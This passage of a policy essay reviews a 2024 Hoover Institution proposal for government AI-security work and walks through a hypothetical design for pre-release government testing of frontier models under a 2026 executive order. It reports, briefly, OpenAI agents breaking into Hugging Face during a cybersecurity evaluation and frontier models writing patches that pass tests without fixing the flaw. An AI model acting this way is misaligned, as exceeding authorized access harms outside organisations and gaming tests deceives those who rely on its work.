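The Hoover interviewer asked Zelikow about critics who oppose regulating AI in advance. He replied that his group had not called for research bans, which would probably be futile, and that governments should instead learn to evaluate and counter the risks. The paper leaves more room for regulation than his answer suggests. It includes the possibility that better-informed governments may choose to limit who can create more advanced AI, oversee the training of new models, or regulate the release of their weights.

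### Three circles of cooperation

The authors want allies involved from the start because the companies' workers and suppliers are spread across many countries. They propose three circles:

| Circle | Who takes part | What they do | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for AI defense | The United States and Britain, then other allies chosen on their merits | Secret work on threats and countermeasures | Outside |
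| Producers and suppliers | Countries that supply chips and other essential technology, alongside a wider community of AI safety institutes | Cooperation on safe use, shared guidance and standards | Welcome in the suppliers' group if it creates an institute |
| Wider international community | Thirty countries on a scientific panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and others | Shared scientific reports and discussion | Already taking part |

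Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that the United States can talk to China about general AI safety, since China shares many of the concerns, but cannot include it in a group that studies the most dangerous capabilities. This separation is sensible because it allows cooperation without sharing secrets. It is less clear why China would join the suppliers. In one version of the idea, members would share the benefits of AI with countries that accepted safeguards, and might enforce the bargain by restricting hardware exports. The United States was already using export controls to hold back its AI competitors.

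The proposal uses historical analogies cautiously, following Zelikow's rule that they suggest possibilities, not probabilities. It says nuclear arms control is probably not a good template, because governments controlled nuclear weapons while companies control AI. It adds that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and that the record of universal agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention is discouraging. It also opposes automatically extending the coalition to the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because that alliance grew out of the particular needs of signals intelligence in the Second World War.

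Zelikow spoke more loosely in the interview. Governments did not try to ban research on nuclear fission after its discovery, he said, so the American government had to stay at the frontier of that research to keep enemies from gaining a decisive advantage. But the same history suggests that a democracy might use such an advantage itself. The United States began its bomb project out of fear of a German bomb, then used the weapon on Japan after Germany had surrendered. A speaker in *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode with the writer Sebastian Mallaby, pointed out that the only atomic bombs dropped in war fell while the United States had a monopoly. The proposal aims to "secure democratic advantage" in AI but does not consider what a democracy might do with it.

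### The partnership with companies

Zelikow and his co-authors see no prospect that public institutions will match the money, staff and knowledge of private companies. Companies would therefore do most of the work, in a partnership the authors compare to those that built American railroads, telecommunications and aerospace. The proposal lists ten issues to settle: legal powers, company duties, money, hardware, land permits, electricity, workers, training data, security standards and the defense of data centers.

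The proposal's advice on these issues is uneven. Its advice on permits is specific. The government should ease permitting for a few projects that serve allied defense, which would be easier than relaxing the rules for every data center. Under the proposal, a company with special government support should not be able to use that support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. The only point about workers is that companies rely on multinational talent and will need to discuss immigration and security restrictions with governments.

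They rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, for legal authority. They read it as allowing the president to give defense work priority for advanced chips, even by commandeering production from Nvidia, and to demand information about any company's AI work. They say the act's Title III also lets the president make companies take part, though the passage they quote says only that the president "may make provision" for moving new technologies into defense. Title I, which covers priorities, gives the president a clearer power to compel.

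The 2024 proposal advises against relying too much on coercion, and a dispute in 2026 illustrates why. Aaronson, in *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*, objected that the Pentagon had called Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, too dangerous for the military to use, while treating it as so essential that the military had to commandeer it. He expects this to discourage other companies from doing defense work. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks governments will inevitably bring frontier AI under national security control, but warns that trusting the process blindly could leave the technology with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". The 2024 proposal includes no new limit on a president who misuses these powers, although the partnership it recommends depends on companies trusting the government.

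### Open weights

The *weights* of a model are the numbers, often billions of them, that a company adjusts during training. An *open-weights model* has public weights, so anyone can run and alter it. The 2024 proposal includes a presumption against releasing a frontier model's weights without an independent evaluation.

They give several reasons. Users can easily remove the safeguards, or retrain the model on harmful material, such as virology papers that would make it a better tutor for someone building a biological weapon. The developer cannot monitor how people use it. People may later find ways to make it far more capable than it was when evaluators tested it, and nobody can recall it. They therefore want evaluators to test versions without safeguards and versions retrained on data that an enemy might use.

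The US Commerce Department had considered the same question in July 2024 and concluded that the future was too uncertain to favor either openness or restriction. The proposal is more cautious, and the best argument for its position is that a company can release a withheld model later but can't take back one it has released. The proposal says evaluators must weigh risks against social benefits, but it fails to do so itself, listing only the risks of open weights. It also doesn't say who would enforce the presumption, noting only that new legislation may be necessary.

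### The threat assessments two years later

In the Hoover Institution's press release, Schmidt called it dangerous to assume that the United States was far ahead in AI. The paper suggested that the world's best open-weights model "might now be Chinese". It relied mainly on thin evidence from the Chinese company Tencent, which reported that its own model had beaten Meta's Llama 3.1 on a broad range of tests. But the judgment has held up. By late 2026 the best open-weights models were Chinese, although the strongest American models, whose weights are secret, were still some months ahead. The 2024 paper also criticized the Chinese military's use of an American model, Llama 3. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, China's military has since been looking to integrate Chinese models into its command and intelligence systems.

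That success weakens one of their recommendations. If an enemy can download a capable Chinese model, holding back an American one of similar quality achieves little. The presumption still matters for American models that are ahead of Chinese ones. The case for the base camp does not depend on the presumption, because governments have even more need to understand dangerous capabilities and prepare defenses if those capabilities spread anyway.

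Zelikow and his co-authors also wrote that "meaningful" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, could happen in 2025. Nobody can score that forecast because they did not define "meaningful." They were right about the direction, since by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research. They wanted governments to prepare a "playbook of options" for this development. To be useful, a playbook would have to tell officials when to use it, based on the share of research done by AI or some other sign.

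The paper names loss of control as one of the two threats but gives it much less attention than misuse. Its detailed scope of work covers company products that people might misuse and weapons that enemies might build. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents fell well short of the out-of-control AGI that worries some scientists, but they did serious things that nobody had authorized. The paper was right to list loss of control as a threat and should have given it its own work program.

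### What the design leaves out

The paper gives no budget, staffing figure or measure of success, and almost its only deadline is 2025. It calls for a "massive public effort" that could mean two hundred people or twenty thousand. Many of its sentences begin with what "governments" will have to do but never name an office, which is a warning sign by the standard of the 2019 method.

In their defense, Zelikow and his coauthors were writing from outside government about a technology whose costs were changing quickly, and they say that governments will have to specify the resources themselves. But they could have given a range, or at least an operational objective. For example, they might have proposed that within a month of gaining access to a new frontier model, a government team should be able to report how much the model would help a skilled attacker once its safeguards were gone. Officials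 could then work out how many people and how much computing power the team would need, and Congress could later check whether the team had succeeded. The paper makes a good case for starting work, but without a target of this kind, officials can't tell when they have done enough.

### Whether studying the danger creates it

The 2024 proposal calls for governments to work with AI models trained to do terrible harm, which it describes as "a fraught, humbling, and morally challenging necessity". An enemy could steal such a model, or its makers could lose control of it. In the interview, Zelikow justified the work by comparing it to biology, where scientists have to develop a virus to develop a vaccine. The proposal also calls for strict security rules, like those governments impose on work with the most dangerous pathogens.

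This is less reassuring because they say elsewhere in the paper that attempts to improve the oversight of highly risky research have been disappointing, even in the United States. The Hugging Face break-in adds to the worry because the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so a test meant to measure a danger harmed an outside organization.

The paper uses much the same argument to defend removing the safeguards from a model that is already public and training a new model for harm. Removing the safeguards adds little danger, since anyone else can do the same. But training a new model for harm creates something that did not exist before, so it should require a much stronger case, including evidence that evaluators could not learn the same thing from a less dangerous experiment.

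### Races and safety standards

Another objection is that treating AI as a national security issue encourages a race. A secret program that trains harmful models would look much the same to China whether it was meant for defense or attack, and the paper does not explain how the coalition would reassure China. The outer circles help somewhat by keeping discussion open. In 2026, the NonZero Newsletter raised a similar disagreement over Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Some people see such models as a reason for international cooperation, and the newsletter criticized a more hawkish response.

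Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race is weakening safety standards. They do not discuss the Hoover paper, but they cite a *TIME* article by Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks as an example of arms-race reasoning. They take as their model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the first formal methods of risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks that people accept. He thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks, while public institutions decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety groups are now deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

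Zelikow and his co-authors largely agree with Starr on this point. They write that evaluators should inform democratic government and are not the right people to balance risks against benefits. They also set aside the military's own use of AI, which is the main concern of Khlaaf and Myers West. But the criticism exposes a weakness in their paper, because they propose neither a level of acceptable risk nor a process for choosing one. They report without objection that sixteen companies promised not to release models above thresholds that the companies themselves considered "intolerable".

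Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing a model's general capabilities, because safety depends on the particular use. Aviation regulators, for instance, approve specific aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. This is a good argument about whether a system is reliable enough for a given job, but it is weaker against tests for misuse, because testers can't know in advance how an attacker will use the model. Their description of dangerous AI capabilities as speculative is also out of date after Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in.

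### The authors' ties to industry

The paper's biographical notes include Schmidt's past leadership of Google and Cuéllar's seat on the board of Inflection AI, but not Schmidt's investments. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence, lists him as a co-founder of Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, energy and computing. Fortune (2026) reported that he had also co-founded and become chairman of Bolt, which plans to control land, generate power and operate data centers. He started Bolt after the paper appeared, but its business overlaps with the paper's advice on land permits and electricity.

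Two of the authors have had roles at Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Matheny among the first five members of the trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. He later left because of a potential conflict of interest, or the appearance of one, according to the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic (2026) announced in January 2026 that Cuéllar had joined the trust. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that he became the company's first chief global affairs officer in August. Anthropic says he stepped down from the trust to take the job, in which he leads the company's policy work and government relations.

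A job that Cuéllar took in 2026 is not evidence of bias in 2024. Some of the paper's advice would also be unwelcome to AI companies. The authors say companies should not evaluate their own work, and they raise the possibility of limiting how far favored companies can expand. Other recommendations would help the industry, or part of it. The authors say governments have an indirect interest in the profits of the companies they rely on, and a presumption against open weights would favor companies that keep their weights secret. Officials should get a second opinion on those points from people with no stake in the outcome.

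## A worked example: government testing of AI models before release

This hypothetical example follows an American official through assessment, design and implementation in deciding what the government should do with early access to a frontier model. It is an original illustration of Zelikow's method, and no government has adopted its proposed objectives, schedules or targets.

### The facts

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to crime and national security, away from questions such as bias. That June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with companies, test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and evaluate foreign models.

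A year later, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how well a model could hack, President Trump gave the lead on cyber testing to other agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), his executive order of June 2, calls for secret tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before giving them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. People often describe this period, inaccurately, as 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some people in the industry wanted 14.

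The order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. It disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice everyone lost access until July 1. OpenAI limited its June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

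The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework.

An official could sort all this as follows:

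| Subject | Known | Unknown | Presumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The order allows up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | What the framework asks of companies, and which have joined | The government can learn something useful in 30 days |
| Cooperation | OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request | Whether companies would cooperate without the threat of export controls | Companies will hand over their most capable versions |
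| Weapons | The order's tests cover cyber capabilities only | Whether the framework covers biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks are the danger to test for first |
| Software repair | Maintainers have fixed a small share of the flaws that Anthropic has reported | How many serious flaws they could fix in 30 days | Early access lets defenders finish before attackers start |
| Adversaries | The best Chinese models are some months behind | How soon a rival will match a particular capability | Delaying an American release also delays an adversary |

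Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain's institute, which needs early access too.

The presumption about software repair deserves the most attention, because the order depends on it and there are figures to check it against. The order's statement of policy is too broad to serve as an objective. Its aims are to promote innovation and security, harden computer systems and protect American technology, but it doesn't define success for any of them. Three narrower objectives would each lead to a different use of the 30 days.

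### Detecting help toward mass-casualty weapons

The operational objective could be for evaluators to determine, within 21 days of receiving a model, whether it would help a small team with some scientific training take a step toward a biological or chemical weapon that the team could not take with existing tools.

The theory of action has three steps. If evaluators get a version of the model without safeguards, they will find any dangerous help it gives before the public can. If they find some, the company will strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. If it does, fewer attackers will get help. The second step depends on the company, because the order lets it ignore a warning, although few companies would want to after June 12. The third step fails if an open-weights model already gives the same help, so evaluators would have to compare each new model with the best open-weights models.

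CAISI should lead the testing, with scientists from the Energy Department's laboratories, because this work is already part of its job. The company would deliver the model on day 1. Evaluators would report by day 21 and retest the company's improved safeguards by day 30. Studies in which volunteers do real laboratory work can take longer than 30 days, so evaluators would have to run them on older models and use the results to judge how much to trust their quicker written tests.

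To check the evaluators' work, a separate team that has not seen their report would spend the three months after release trying to get dangerous help from the model. Every serious capability the evaluators missed would count against them, as would every warning the second team could not reproduce.

Thirty days suits this objective fairly well. The evaluators have one model to examine, and the company that built it can change its safeguards without waiting for anyone else.

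### Giving defenders time to fix software

The theory of action is that if defenders use a new model first, they can find and fix software flaws before attackers have a model as good. Fixing those flaws involves thousands of people who work for neither the government nor the AI company.

The best public figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives partners access to Mythos to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, reports what it finds to the maintainers, many of them volunteers, and lists these findings in a public ledger. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 findings marked as fixed on November 2 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers but not marked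 as fixed. About 4 percent of the combined 5,083 flaws had therefore been marked as fixed.

Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported on its dashboard for the same day, or about 12 percent. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this larger count of patched flaws includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. This count is probably the better measure of repair.

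Neither percentage measures the share of reports fixed within 30 days, because both mix old reports with new ones. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between September 8 and November 2, so maintainers may have had many of the reports for only a few weeks. Some reports describe nothing that needs fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check and warns that these may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity.

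A true 30-day rate would be the share of confirmed flaws reported on a given day that had patches 30 days later. Anthropic should have the dates needed to calculate it.

The dashboard allows a rough estimate of the pace of patching. It showed 421 patched flaws in early September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. That was an increase of 208 in about eight weeks, or roughly 110 every 30 days. Another 4,458 reported flaws still had no known patch. At that pace, a 30-day head start would make little difference to the total.

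Much of the delay comes before repair starts. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) calls the company's human capacity to validate findings the bottleneck. Giving the government another powerful model for a month would add to the backlog unless the government also hired people to check the findings.

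Defenders also can't simply leave the repairs to AI. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex, high-impact flaws. Both had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Companies have since released stronger models, and six hard cases are weak evidence about easy ones, but a maintainer would still need to check the patches.

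Thirty days could be valuable to a large company with a security staff but almost useless to a volunteer with a day job. Early in the project, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release had contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

The government also doesn't need to have every flaw fixed. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and has been a persistent critic of Glasswing, found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The count can't include attacks nobody noticed, but it is a reason to concentrate on the few flaws that would do the most damage. People would have to choose those flaws, because Claude called 91.5 percent of the findings that both it and maintainers had rated critical or high in severity, while maintainers called 51.3 percent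 critical or high.

A better operational objective would therefore cover a short list of programs, perhaps the 100 that hospitals, banks and utilities rely on most. By the day of general release, maintainers should have patched every flaw in those programs that evaluators could turn into a working attack, and the main operators should have installed the patches. The choreography might look like this:

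- **Days 1 to 5:** The clearinghouse, which the Treasury runs with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, searches the 100 programs with the new model.
- **Days 3 to 12:** Paid reviewers reproduce the worst findings and discard the rest. Each confirmed flaw goes to its maintainer on the day of confirmation, with a proposed patch.
- **Days 5 to 30:** Government-funded engineers help any maintainer who asks.
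- **Day 30 onward:** Trusted partners receive the model, check their own systems and install patches. General release follows when they meet the target, or after a fixed limit such as 60 more days.

The order reserves the 30 days for the government, so maintainers benefit from them only if the clearinghouse starts reporting flaws immediately. The order does not set the length of the next stage, when trusted partners have the model. For GPT-5.6, 12 days passed between the limited launch and the reported approval.

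The order also directs the budget office to look for grants for "advanced AI vulnerability detection." If checking and repair are the bottlenecks, that money would do more good paying reviewers and maintainers.

To measure success, the clearinghouse would publish the share of confirmed flaws patched 30, 60 and 90 days after reporting, and the share of operators who had installed the patches. Some flaws would miss any such deadline. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. But it accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure, or in a shared technical standard, can take longer to fix. The government would need a separate plan for those, such as disconnecting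 the most exposed systems.

### Keeping capabilities from adversaries

Here the government would use early access to decide who else may have the model. If officials learn that a model would give a hostile state or criminal group an important new ability, they can restrict the model. If they do, the adversary will go without that ability for long enough to matter.

The operational objective has to specify how long that is. The objective might be that no hostile government gains a particular capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help, for six months after an American company first achieves it. The NSA would check the company's defenses against theft during the 30 days, because restrictions on customers would not work if the weights were stolen. Intelligence agencies would estimate when rivals will match the model. The Commerce Department would then decide on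 export controls, with an end date and exceptions for allies.

Before imposing each restriction, officials would write down when they expect an adversary to match the capability, both with the restriction and without it. They can later check only the first date, but a restriction that was supposed to gain six months has plainly failed if the adversary catches up in one month.

The main weakness is that rivals build their own models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. If the June 12 controls were meant to deny rivals access to Anthropic's models, they could have done so for at most 19 days, since the models were available again on July 1.

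This objective also conflicts with fixing software, because open-source maintainers live all over the world. Stenberg is Swedish, so a ban on foreign users would stop him from using the restricted model to check his own code, which American companies and agencies run.

Of the three objectives, weapons detection makes the best use of 30 days. Software repair is worth pursuing if the government pays for reviewers and bases its deadline on when patches are ready instead of on a fixed date. Denial depends much more on how well companies guard their model weights and how fast rivals advance than on a month of early access.

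### What implementation has shown so far

Agencies can act quickly. They met the 60-day deadline for the framework, and companies have cooperated. The records the government is withholding include 28 messages in which it told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages run from June 25 to September 17, and the framework is dated July 31, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the rules.

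That isn't necessarily bad, because Zelikow wants officials to learn from practice, and a few real cases may have improved the framework. But outsiders can't tell whether they did. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration withheld the documents despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. Without the text, outsiders can't find out whether the framework has an objective or compare that objective with the results.

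The June 12 controls also changed what "voluntary" means. The Center for American Progress argues that they amounted to a threat against every other developer, and it treats OpenAI's limited launch two weeks later as the result. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but officials can no longer take a company's cooperation as evidence that the framework is attractive in itself.

### The case for and against

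The main argument for a government role is that a company gains from releasing a model early, while most of the harm from a biological attack or a wave of hacking would fall on people who had no say in the decision. The government also has the secret intelligence that the 2024 Hoover paper cited in its call for independent evaluation, and it can bring banks, utilities and rival companies together to repair shared software. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group fiercely critical of the administration, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

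It objects to the power that the present system gives the president. Congress has not explicitly authorized him to decide when companies may release AI models, and he is doing so under rules that the public can't read. The group points out that the White House could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk." A company in a dispute with the government therefore has reason to worry that a safety review won't be impartial.

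This is a stronger argument against a secret power to block models than against testing them. Congress could keep the testing and limit the power by giving evaluators no say over release and requiring any restriction to be public, temporary and open to challenge in court. The Center for American Progress recommends most of these limits. The NSA has good reason to keep the details of the cyber tests secret, because attackers might learn from them. Attackers seem much less likely to benefit from knowing who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal.
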